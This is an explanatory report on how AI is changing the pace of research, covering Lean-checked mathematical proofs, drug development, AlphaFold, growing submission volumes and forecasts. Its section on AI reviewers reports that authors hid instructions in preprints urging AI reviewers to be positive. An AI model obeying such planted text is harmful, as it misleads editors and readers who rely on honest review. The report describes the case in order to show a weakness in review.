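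A computer checked the proof in Lean. However, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showed the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one OpenAI had published. The Lean check still establishes the theorem, but it does not verify the written argument.

Alpöge and Buckmaster worked on similar questions with AI but did much more of the work themselves. In September, they proved that several fluid equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Terence Tao said at the time that they had extended an approach developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) wrote that AI had contributed significantly to the arguments and that Alpöge and Buckmaster had spent several weeks reworking them into an acceptable form. In November, they showed that the Navier–Stokes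 equations can break down even without an outside force.

OpenAI's next major proof, released on 26 October, concerned quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Physicists had used the theory for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, three of space and one of time. The AI proof supplies one for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter, and so solves half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, which asks whether the theory has a "mass gap" (a minimum energy above zero for its particles), was still open in late November, as Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*.

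A computer had checked the Yang–Mills proof before its release, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues describe the committee's complaint that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof builds on. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, OpenAI has named no human authors on the mathematical results it has posted since May. Readers can therefore learn little from the author line about how much people contributed.

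### How the Riemann proof came about

Claude needed more human guidance on the Riemann hypothesis. In August, it tried to prove the hypothesis and failed, but made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Alpöge, then examined that work to see how it related to earlier results.

The successful attempt took much less time than anyone expected. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account, whose timeline runs from a result OpenAI announced on 6 October to a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis on 16 November, less than six weeks later. Quanta's reporter described months of guided work, which presumably includes work Alpöge and Claude did together before October.

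Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for function fields, which consist of fractions of polynomials but behave much like ordinary fractions. One proof, by Sergei Stepanov, depends on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same root. Multiplicity has no obvious counterpart for whole numbers. The two ideas that Alpöge had carried over from a simpler setting led him and Claude to look for a substitute.

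Claude then proposed imitating multiplicity with a chain of "theta lifts", which transfer information between families of highly symmetric functions. For a sum over the numbers up to X, the chain would have √X links, or a thousand when X is a million. Alpöge expected this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

Checking such a proof by ordinary means would have been hopeless. Williams thinks it probably contains more Lean code than people have ever written. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed that the formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly that statement, and that several independent programs accept every step. Two of those programs come with proofs that they cannot accept a false argument,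 as long as standard set theory is sound.

The four checks took about a day, whereas checking a major proof usually takes months (Yates, 2026, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*). But the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, also requires that mathematicians understand the proof (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic*).

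### Whether AI joined distant specialities

The unit distance result is the clearest case of AI doing what Jones hoped for. The question belongs to geometry but the tools came from number theory, so a geometer looking for the same answer would have had to learn a second field or find a colleague who knew it. The discovery was a recombination in Jones's sense. The mathematician Tim Gowers, quoted in Quanta Magazine, observed that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans".

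The Riemann proof draws on a wide range of mathematics, but most of it lies within number theory and neighbouring subjects. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) reported that, on a first look, the proof appears to use the full power of modern arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, which links number theory to the study of symmetry. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, thinks it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone has mastered all of that. In Jones's model, the idea needed a very large breadth of knowledge, k, and Claude supplied much of what Alpöge lacked.

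It is still unclear how much breadth the proof needs. Alpöge expects others to simplify it massively, perhaps very soon. If a short version needs only a few of the tools, the range of tools in the original will reflect how Claude searched more than what the problem required. Alpöge, a number theorist, also chose the two ideas to combine, so the case doesn't show that Claude could have helped a newcomer in the same way.

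The work on fluids depended less on distant fields. Tao describes the November proof as following one of the expected routes. Alpöge and Buckmaster first built an approximate solution numerically and then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Alpöge was working far from his own specialty, and AI may have made it easier for him to contribute, but he also had Buckmaster, an expert on fluid equations, as a partner.

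Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October took a single prompt, according to the Quanta Magazine report that Torres summarises. Someone who needs only to state a problem can skip nearly all the learning that a proof would once have required. But ordinary users do not always get such good results. The mathematician Johannes Schmitt told Quanta about people who publish long technical manuscripts outside their main area of expertise. These manuscripts do not mention AI but show the typical signs of bad AI writing.

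AI has therefore let mathematicians skip some learning they previously needed, at least for solving problems that are already precisely stated. Famous successes don't show how often this happens, because companies have less reason to publicise failures. A better measure would be the share of all attempted problems that AI solves with tools from a distant field, compared with the share that human specialists solve that way.

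### A drug from target to approval

A drug developer also starts with ideas and calculations, but then has to find out what a molecule does in a living body. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul, Mytelka and colleagues, 2010) estimates how long each step typically takes and how often projects get through it. The last column of the table gives a rough judgement of where AI can save time.

| Step | Typical time | Chance of success | Where AI saves time |
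|---|---|---|---|
| Find a molecule that acts on the target | 1 year | 80% | Predicting protein shapes, screening molecules by computer |
| Develop it into a promising series | 1.5 years | 75% | Designing molecules |
| Refine the best molecule | 2 years | 85% | Choosing which versions to make |
| Test safety in cells and animals | 1 year | 69% | Predicting some toxic effects |
| Phase I: safety in a small group of people | 1.5 years | 54% | Little |
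| Phase II: first test of benefit in patients | 2.5 years | 34% | Choosing suitable patients |
| Phase III: large trials | 2.5 years | 70% | Recruiting patients, analysing data |
| Regulators' review | 1.5 years | 91% | Preparing and reading documents |

The steps add up to 13.5 years. Multiplying the success rates gives a project that starts with a chosen target about a 4% chance of producing an approved drug. A drug that enters Phase I has about a 12% chance of approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) found a similar 13.8%, so the older estimates are still reasonable.

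If AI made the first three steps instantaneous, development would take nine years, so each drug would arrive 1.5 times as fast. A higher success rate would be worth more. If 50% of drugs passed Phase II instead of 34%, the same number of trials would produce 47% more approved drugs every year. Shortening the early steps would make each drug available sooner, but it would increase the number of new drugs per year only if more good candidates also entered trials.

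Rentosertib, a treatment for a disease that scars the lungs, shows how uneven the time savings can be. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren et al., 2024) reports that it took roughly 18 months to get from the search for a target to a candidate ready for safety tests. The table gives about four and a half years for the same stretch, not counting the search for a target.

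After that, development slowed to roughly the normal pace. Insilico had its candidate in early 2021, but the first results on whether patients benefit did not appear in a journal until June 2025. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) describes a trial in which 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could breathe out rose by 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. This is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients and the placebo group had 17. Larger and longer trials have to establish whether the benefit is real and lasts.

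### What AlphaFold solved

AlphaFold removed a serious obstacle near the start of this process. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. By 2021, experimenters had worked out the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins, often spending months or years on each. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper et al., 2021) showed that AlphaFold could often predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids about as accurately as an experiment. DeepMind later published predictions for more than 200 million proteins.

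AlphaFold also reduced how much some biologists need to learn. A biologist who wants to know a protein's approximate shape can now look up a prediction instead of mastering X-ray crystallography or finding a colleague who has.

Researchers still determine protein shapes by experiment, however. The Innovation Growth Lab, a research group that studies innovation policy, found that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, according to DeepMind's 2025 review of AlphaFold's first five years. Part of the difference may arise because productive laboratories tend to try new tools early. But AlphaFold would also help with the experiments themselves, because crystallographers have to turn a pattern of scattered X-rays into a shape, and a good prediction gives them a starting point.

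AlphaFold's predictions can also be wrong. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared them with X-ray data in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses and accelerate but do not replace experimental structure determination*. Many matched closely, but even some that AlphaFold rated as very reliable had the wrong overall arrangement or errors in fine detail. A small error may not matter for identifying a protein's family, but it can mislead a chemist designing a molecule to fit a pocket in the protein's surface.

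An accurate protein structure helps a drug designer with only part of the work. In *AlphaFold accelerates artificial intelligence powered drug discovery* (2023), Ren and colleagues report that they started from a predicted structure of CDK20, a protein linked to liver cancer, and within 30 days found a compound that bound to it, after making only seven. Chemists then had to make it bind more strongly. Later, trials would have to show that it reaches the tumour, spares healthy tissue and helps patients live longer. AlphaFold does not predict any of these outcomes, and whether patients live longer also depends on whether CDK20 was the right target.

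### How AI-designed drugs have done in trials

The best early count of results is *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024), which covers trials completed by the end of 2023. Twenty-one of the 24 molecules that had finished Phase I succeeded, as did four of the ten that had finished Phase II.

If the true Phase I success rate were 21 out of 24 and the later rates stayed at those in the table, about 19% of drugs entering trials would be approved instead of 12%. This large gain is plausible because designers can use AI to avoid molecules that are likely to be toxic or to break down too quickly. However, small companies that need good news for investors may also take a drug into Phase II that a large firm would have dropped.

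The Phase II results matter more for judging whether AI understands disease better than people do, because that is where most drugs prove ineffective. Four of the ten drugs succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. But with so few drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so the results are consistent with either a large improvement or none.

Later results have been mixed. In May 2025, Recursion, a company that uses AI to analyse images of cells, dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain because longer treatment had not confirmed early signs of benefit. In December 2025, the drug company Takeda reported that zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, had succeeded in Phase III trials. Its discoverers had relied heavily on software that simulates the physics of how molecules bind, so its success supports computer-aided design in general more than recent AI. At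 the end of 2025, regulators had not approved any drug designed by generative AI.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can speed up some of the physical work that AI cannot do alone. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested the mixtures, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next batch. After six rounds and more than 36,000 reactions, the cost of making the protein was 40% below the previous best.

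This task was well suited to automation because each reaction takes hours rather than years, thousands can run side by side, and a machine can measure how much protein comes out. The result concerned a single, well-studied protein, and people still had to help prepare the materials. A laboratory could not use the same method to find out whether a drug prevents strokes.

Better equipment can also extract more information from each experiment. Most automated chemistry systems measure a reaction only after it has settled. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) kept changing the conditions as the chemicals flowed through a tube and measured the result continuously. This produced at least ten times as much data as the usual method and saved chemicals. They were making quantum dots, tiny light-emitting crystals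 that form quickly and whose quality can be judged from their colour.

In other projects, AI does the reasoning and people do the experiments. *Robin* (Ghareeb and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. The system read the literature on dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, then proposed drugs to test and analysed the results of experiments that people ran on cells. It identified ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma, as a possible treatment. The project took about two and a half months, but the drug still has to be tested in patients with the disease.

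### Doing fewer experiments

People who expect much faster progress can reply that AI does not have to speed up each experiment if it makes many of them unnecessary. The argument is strong for early research. If a chemist needs 20 rounds of making and testing molecules, and each round takes five weeks, the work lasts nearly two years. If AI chooses better molecules and cuts the rounds to five, the work lasts about six months.

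The same approach saves much less time in Phase III, because companies usually need only one round of trials, often two run in parallel, and that round takes years. AI can help them avoid a failed round, but they will still need at least one unless regulators accept a different kind of evidence.

Avoiding failures could still help a great deal. *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (Minikel et al., 2024) found that drugs are 2.6 times as likely to get from Phase I to the market when human genetic evidence links their target to the disease. AI had little to do with this finding, but it shows how much depends on choosing the right target. If AI could find equally good evidence for the targets that now lack it, companies could bring many more drugs to market with the same number of trials. Since trials are the bottleneck, this would speed up medicine more than faster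 chemistry would.

AI may not have the data it would need to simulate a drug's effects on the whole body. The literature contains an enormous amount about proteins and cells but much less about what happens when a new drug changes one process in a sick person for several years. Companies run trials partly to find this out. Researchers would have to train a simulation on data from trials or long-term patient records, and then test its predictions before they could trust it.

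Regulators are already willing to replace some experiments. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for antibody drugs, partly in favour of computer models and lab-grown human tissue. But eliminating the whole year of safety tests in the table would only cut a drug's development time from 13.5 years to 12.5. Researchers could save more time by measuring an early sign of benefit, such as a change in the blood, instead of waiting for patients to get worse or die. They would first need at least one full-length study to show that the early sign predicts the later outcome.

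COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that the usual durations can be shortened. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within days of the virus's genome becoming public in January 2020, and American regulators authorised it in December. Governments paid for factories before the results were in, and companies overlapped steps that normally follow one another. But the trials also finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus, and trials for a disease that takes ten years to develop would not have that advantage. The speed in 2020 came mostly from money and urgency, although AI could help reproduce the better planning.

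### Why evidence about people takes years

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how slowly evidence can arrive even when the software is ready at the start and works almost instantly. Gommers and colleagues (2026) report its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening…*. The trial enrolled about 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. Radiologists used AI to help read the scans of half the women, while each scan from the other half was read by two radiologists without AI, as is normal in Europe.

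Measuring radiologists' reading workload only required counting the scans people had read, so the researchers could already report in 2023 that AI had cut it by 44%. Learning whether the AI group had missed fewer dangerous cancers took longer, because the researchers had to follow the women for two years to see who received a diagnosis between screenings. The final results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman had enrolled.

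Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, without causing more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group (82 cases against 93), but the difference was not statistically significant. If the true reduction is 12%, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming it. Measuring whether AI prevents deaths would take even longer, because many women live for years after a diagnosis.

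The software also ages during a trial this long. By January 2026, the program that the Swedish radiologists started using in 2021 was nearly five years old, and hospitals that wanted a newer program had to decide whether the evidence still applied.

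## Checking, publishing and absorbing more results

Once researchers have a result, editors and reviewers must check it, and other researchers must find it and learn what they need from it. AI that helps people produce more results also creates more of this work. The burden of knowledge gets lighter only if AI raises the amount a researcher can absorb faster than it raises the amount there is to absorb.

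### More papers from scientists who use AI

*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of scientists who use AI. It covers 41.3 million papers published between 1980 and 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers trained a program to identify from a paper's title and abstract whether the research had used AI. The program had an F1 score of 0.875 when compared with experts' labels. This score is lowered by both missed papers and false alarms, and its maximum is 1. The program identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

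Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project after an average of 7.3 years, compared with 8.7 for those who did not. Among scientists at similar early stages of their careers, AI users still published more and were cited more, though differences in ambition or funding could explain part of the gap.

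As a group, the AI papers covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of papers and measured how far the most distant paper lay from the centre of each batch. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. The difference was small, but it appeared in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields. Scientists used AI most where data were plentiful, so AI may draw them towards subjects that others have already measured thoroughly.

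Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues suspect that some researchers are unknowingly duplicating each other's work, in which case readers would learn little from the additional papers. As evidence, they report that the most similar pairs of papers that did not cite each other were much closer in subject than the most similar pairs that did. However, their sample had about ten times as many pairs without a citation, and the closest pair in a larger group tends to be closer anyway.

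Most of the AI in this study lacks the breadth that could offset the burden of knowledge. Common methods included support vector machines and image-recognition networks, which scientists train for a particular task. The program searched papers for the use of AI in the research, regardless of who wrote the text, although Musser (2026), in *Risky Business*, describes the flagged papers as written wholly or partly by AI. A biologist who used a chatbot to understand the literature would usually count as a non-user.

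Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, studied chatbots more directly. They used 2.1 million preprints posted from January 2018 to June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law). To detect AI writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared its word choices with those in the originals. They assumed that authors started using AI with their first abstract flagged as AI-written, then compared changes in these authors' output with those of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

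After adoption, output was 36% higher on arXiv, 53% higher on bioRxiv and 60% higher on SSRN. The gain reached 89% among researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions and was as low as 24% among those with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Much of the gain therefore probably came from help with writing English. If every arXiv author produced 36% more, readers would have to absorb 36% more to follow the same share of new papers. The time saved by the Harvard AI tutor would let them absorb only 22% more.

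The study also found that good writing had become a worse guide to quality. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no signs of AI, but less likely to if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. An editor can therefore no longer take fluent technical prose as a sign that the author knows the subject, though this doesn't mean that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

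*Scientific production in the era of large language models* (2026), a commentary with the same title as the study, attributes AI detectors' poor reputation to their use on individual texts. But Kusumegi and colleagues date each author's adoption of AI from one abstract, so errors on individual texts matter here too. A prolific author has more abstracts that could trigger the detector, and the first flag may come during a productive period that would have happened without AI. The detector also misses people who edit AI text heavily.

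The study's evidence on reading is more encouraging. Microsoft added GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, so Kusumegi and colleagues compared what Bing and Google users opened on arXiv before and after then. Bing users began to open books 26% more often relative to Google users, and to open slightly newer and less-cited papers. This comparison doesn't depend on detecting AI text, although people who moved to Bing for its chatbot may have had different interests from its earlier users. The finding is compatible with the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found, because a scientist can read widely and still write about a popular subject with plenty of data.

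### More submissions than reviewers can handle

The number of papers has grown faster since the data in both studies end. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Growth rose from about 10% a year over the first eight years to about 40% a year over the last two. At 40%, the share of new papers that someone with a fixed amount of reading time can follow halves in about two years. A limit of two submissions a month per author took effect in October, yet arXiv received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

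arXiv needed the limit because volunteers screen the papers, and the September submissions alone led to almost 9,000 support requests. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on volunteers' time instead of on how much science people do. That is a fair description of a bottleneck, though removing the limit would only pass the work of screening on to readers.

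Journals face a similar increase. Hansen (2026) reports in *The Pressure Point* that ScholarOne, which many journals use to handle manuscripts, received 3.86 million submissions in 2025. Dahl (2026), who runs ScholarOne, found that submissions in the first quarter of 2026 were 33% higher than a year earlier. They rose by 81% at the smallest journals and 20% at the largest. People may be sending hasty AI-assisted papers to journals poorly equipped to screen them, but Dahl cautions that legitimate growth in new fields could produce the same pattern.

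Until 2025, editors kept most of the increase out of these journals. In 2022 they rejected 1.69 papers without review for every one they accepted, and in 2025 they rejected 2.49. Since the number of these rejections grew by 72%, acceptances must have grown by only about 17%, or 5.3% a year. That is close to the 5.5% annual growth in the literature that Jones reported long before ChatGPT. However, some of the rejected papers will have appeared elsewhere, and these figures don't cover the surge of 2026.

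The number of reviewers has not kept up with requests for reviews. ScholarOne's pool of reviewers grew by 54% between 2018 and 2025, according to its owner, Silverchair. NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026) says that invitations to review more than doubled over that period, while the share accepted fell from 43% to 22%. If invitations only slightly more than doubled, reviewers agreed to about as many reviews as in 2018, and the average member of the pool agreed to about a third fewer. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (2026), Turner describes a journal that rejected his paper unread because it had too few people to review it.

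Conferences can recruit their authors as reviewers. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Recruiting authors works if the extra papers come from extra people. But Boboris reports a sharp rise in submissions per author, and someone who writes twice as many papers doesn't have twice as much time to review.

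Some authors also seem not to check their own papers. The Next Web describes a study that found that one in 2,828 papers contained at least one made-up reference in 2023, rising to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. The rate is still below 0.4%, but a made-up reference is unusually easy to prove, and the same authors may have missed errors that are harder to spot. arXiv now suspends authors for a year over clear evidence of unchecked AI output. According to CERN Courier, such evidence includes a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers from an experiment.

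### Why researchers may spend saved time on more papers

Researchers may use the time AI saves to write more papers rather than to make each one better. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain why in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology in science*, using a model from biology that describes how long an animal should feed in one place before moving on.

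Each project starts with a discovery phase of length s, after which the researcher learns its potential value, v, and either drops the project or develops it. Development takes required work, a, such as drawing figures and formatting the paper. The researcher can add discretionary work, b, such as follow-up experiments and extra checks. The finished paper is worth v × z(b), where z(b) is the share of the potential value realised. This share rises with b, but each extra month adds less than the one before.

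The researcher wants to produce as much value per month as possible over many projects. If λ is the highest rate the researcher can achieve, it is best to stop improving a paper when

v × z′(b) = λ

where z′(b) is how much z would rise with a little more work. In other words, the researcher stops when another month on this paper would add less than a month spent on new projects. By making researchers faster, AI raises λ, so time spent polishing a paper costs more in forgone projects.

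The effect of AI depends on which stage of research it speeds up. If it shortens discovery, researchers drop more weaker projects and develop the remaining ones less thoroughly. If it shortens required work, they publish weaker projects they would once have dropped, and again develop each one less thoroughly. If it speeds up discretionary work, they develop each project more thoroughly, because each hour spent improving a project achieves more.

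To get a sense of the sizes, suppose all projects have the same potential value, discovery takes four months, required work takes two months, and z(b) = 1 − e^(−b/3), with b in months.

| What AI speeds up | Discretionary work per paper | Share of potential realised | Papers a year | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 months | 78% | 1.1 | 1 |
| Discovery and required work, twofold | 3.4 months | 68% | 1.9 | 1.43 |
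| Discretionary work, twofold | 2.9 months | 86% | 1.3 | 1.30 |
| Everything, twofold | 2.3 months | 78% | 2.3 | 2 |

When AI halves the time for discovery and required work, the researcher writes 63% more papers but produces only 43% more value. Readers must read about 14% more papers to get the same value.

Duede and colleagues conclude that AI leads researchers to do "more, less well". Researchers become less thorough only if AI helps more with starting projects and meeting the minimum requirements than with improving the work. If AI speeds up every stage equally, as in the last row, papers are just as thorough as before. An economist whose AI agent can run 50 extra checks overnight might well publish more thorough papers, but a field biologist who gets help only with the writing probably wouldn't.

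The model also assumes that AI makes no more errors than people do and that universities keep their present rules. If universities instead judged candidates on their three best papers, candidates would have less reason to hurry on to the next paper.

### The cost of checking

A researcher who submits another paper doesn't pay for the time that editors, reviewers and readers spend on it. If producing a paper takes g hours, checking it takes c hours, and a share p of papers are sound, then

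hours per sound paper = (g + c) / p

Suppose g is 1,000 hours, c is 20 hours and half of all papers are sound. Each sound paper then takes 2,040 hours, 40 of them for checking. If AI cuts g to 200 hours but only a fifth of papers are sound, the total per sound paper drops to 1,100 hours, while the checking time rises from 40 hours to 100. If reviewers have no more time than before, they can approve only 40% as many sound papers.

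Bad attempts do much less harm if a machine can check them. An AI system can fail to prove a theorem a thousand times without anyone having to read the failed proofs, because Lean rejects them. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what it should, as volunteers did for the Riemann hypothesis, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof. In software, automated tests catch many errors, but colleagues still have to review the code.

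In experimental science, the most convincing check is often to repeat the experiment, which can cost as much as the original. A reviewer can spot a poor method by reading the paper, but can't tell whether a contaminated sample produced the result. Historians can't check an interpretation with Lean or by repeating an experiment, so they have to rely on other historians' judgment. Producing results faster should therefore add to reliable knowledge soonest in mathematics, and much later in fields where checking requires new experiments or expert judgment.

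### AI as a reviewer and reader

AI could reduce the effort of checking as well as writing. Silverchair reports that 53% of reviewers already use it for reviewing tasks, most of them without guidance from publishers.

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. AI sent comments to the writers of more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, pointing out vague criticism and possible misunderstandings. Of the reviewers who received comments, 27% revised their reviews. The revised versions were about 80 words longer on average, and researchers who did not know which version was which found them more informative. AI can therefore help people write better reviews, but in this trial it added to reviewers' work and did not replace any of them.

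Letting AI make the decision is riskier, because authors can manipulate it. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive. Publishers can search for hidden text, but the headline of Ananya (2026), *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool*, suggests the problem remained a year later. An author can also keep revising a paper until a widely used model gives it a favorable review, which is impossible with an anonymous human reviewer.

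Even when authors and reviewers use AI honestly, both can miss the same error. In Dahl's example, an author doesn't notice that AI has invented a reference, and neither does a reviewer who relies on AI to get through the paper quickly. A program that looks up every reference would easily catch that mistake, but an error in reasoning that both the author's and the reviewer's models tend to make would be harder to catch.

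AI can also help researchers absorb published papers. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) tested a system that searches 45 million open-access papers before it answers a scientific question. Experts preferred its strongest version's answers to those written by other experts 70% of the time. The search matters because OpenAI's GPT-4o invented references in 78% to 90% of cases without it.

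Summaries can mislead even when all the references are real. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, AI summaries had nearly five times the odds of making too broad a claim. For example, "the treatment helped patients in this trial" may become "the treatment helps patients". Newer models may do better, but this error matters a great deal for the burden of knowledge because people reading outside their own field are the least likely to notice the missing qualification.

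Researchers also have to learn to use the tools. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, tracked how often papers used 62 language models in their research methods. With each later release year, models reached their peak use 27% sooner and stayed in wide use for 23% less time. These figures probably exaggerate the decline, because the study left out models whose use was still rising, so the recent models it included were those that peaked early. Most researchers can switch chatbots easily, but someone who wants to check a result may find that the model used to produce it is no longer available.

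### Building on results that people don't understand

Much of the burden would disappear if people could use results without understanding them, and to some extent they already do. Number theorists proved many theorems assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and these all became established when the proof of the hypothesis passed the checks, although hardly anyone understands that proof. Biologists use AlphaFold's predictions without knowing how the program made them. In Lean, a new proof can use any theorem the computer has already checked, so an AI system can build on a theorem without anyone reading its proof or the new one.

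People who think understanding is necessary can reply that a theorem is often less useful than the method behind it. Mathematicians want a proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect it to contain ideas for solving other problems. Someone who knows only that a result is true may also struggle to see which question to ask next. Outside mathematics, understanding helps people judge when a result will stop holding. A doctor who knows why a drug works has a better chance of predicting which patients it will harm.

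The model by Mi and colleagues, in which AI condenses knowledge before people recombine it, shows how much could depend on this. If N is the stock of knowledge and A is how well AI condenses it, people have N/A left to absorb. In the long run that amount has to stay steady, so N can grow only as fast as A. The economy's long-run growth rate is therefore

g = m / ν

where m is how fast AI gets better at condensing knowledge and ν is the percentage by which knowledge grows when technology improves by 1%. If ν is 1 and AI condenses knowledge 3% better each year, the economy grows at 3% a year, however many researchers it has.

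This conclusion assumes that only people have new ideas. An OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture without human help, so the assumption is too strong for mathematics. Human understanding limits research much less where AI can choose a promising step and a machine can check it. It is still a serious limit where people have to choose the questions, judge the evidence or take responsibility for acting on it, as in medicine.

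AI could also make its own results easier to understand, for example by helping mathematicians shorten the Riemann proof. If a graduate student can learn the shortened proof in a year, it could replace some of what number theorists now have to study. If the shortest version is still thousands of pages long, most number theorists will have to use the theorem without learning why it is true.

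## What the forecasts of faster research require

Experiments, chips and the need to check and absorb results all limit how much AI can speed up research. Forecasters disagree about how tight these limits are, but less than it seems, because they are often predicting different things. Some predict how much faster AI software will improve, while others predict the effect on one science, all of science or economic growth. For example, AI software could improve ten times as fast with little effect on how soon new medicines reach patients.

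### What each forecaster expects to speed up

For AI research, the most precise dates come from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In October 2025 he called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). These dates are for AI capabilities, and Altman gave no rate of progress with them. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and others, goes further. In it, AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any human's, during 2027.

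Amodei's October 2024 forecast fits 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years, which means progress 5 to 20 times as fast. The period begins when "powerful AI" arrives, which he thought could be as early as 2026. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argued in 2025 that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade, a tenfold speed-up across all technology.

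Working scientists expect less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) describes a survey of 250 scientists, who imagined an important discovery in their field that would take ten years without AI. 72% expected AI to bring it forward by at least three years, and 21.6% by seven or more. The median scientist therefore expected the discovery to take three to seven years instead of ten, a speedup of 1.4 to 3.3 times. The respondents had all applied for expanded access to ChatGPT, so they were probably keener on AI than their colleagues.

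Benjamin Jones considers a rise in economic growth of 1.2 or 1.5 times much more feasible than a tenfold one, but gives no date.

| Forecaster | What speeds up | Speed-up | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | AI's ability to do AI research | None given | September 2026 and March 2028 |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo | AI software | From automated coding to superintelligence in about a year | 2027 |
| Amodei | Biology | 5 to 20 times | Within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI |
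| MacAskill and Moorhouse | All technology | 10 times | Over a decade |
| Median surveyed scientist | A discovery in the scientist's own field | 1.4 to 3.3 times | Within 10 years |
| Jones | Economic growth | 1.2 to 1.5 times | No date |

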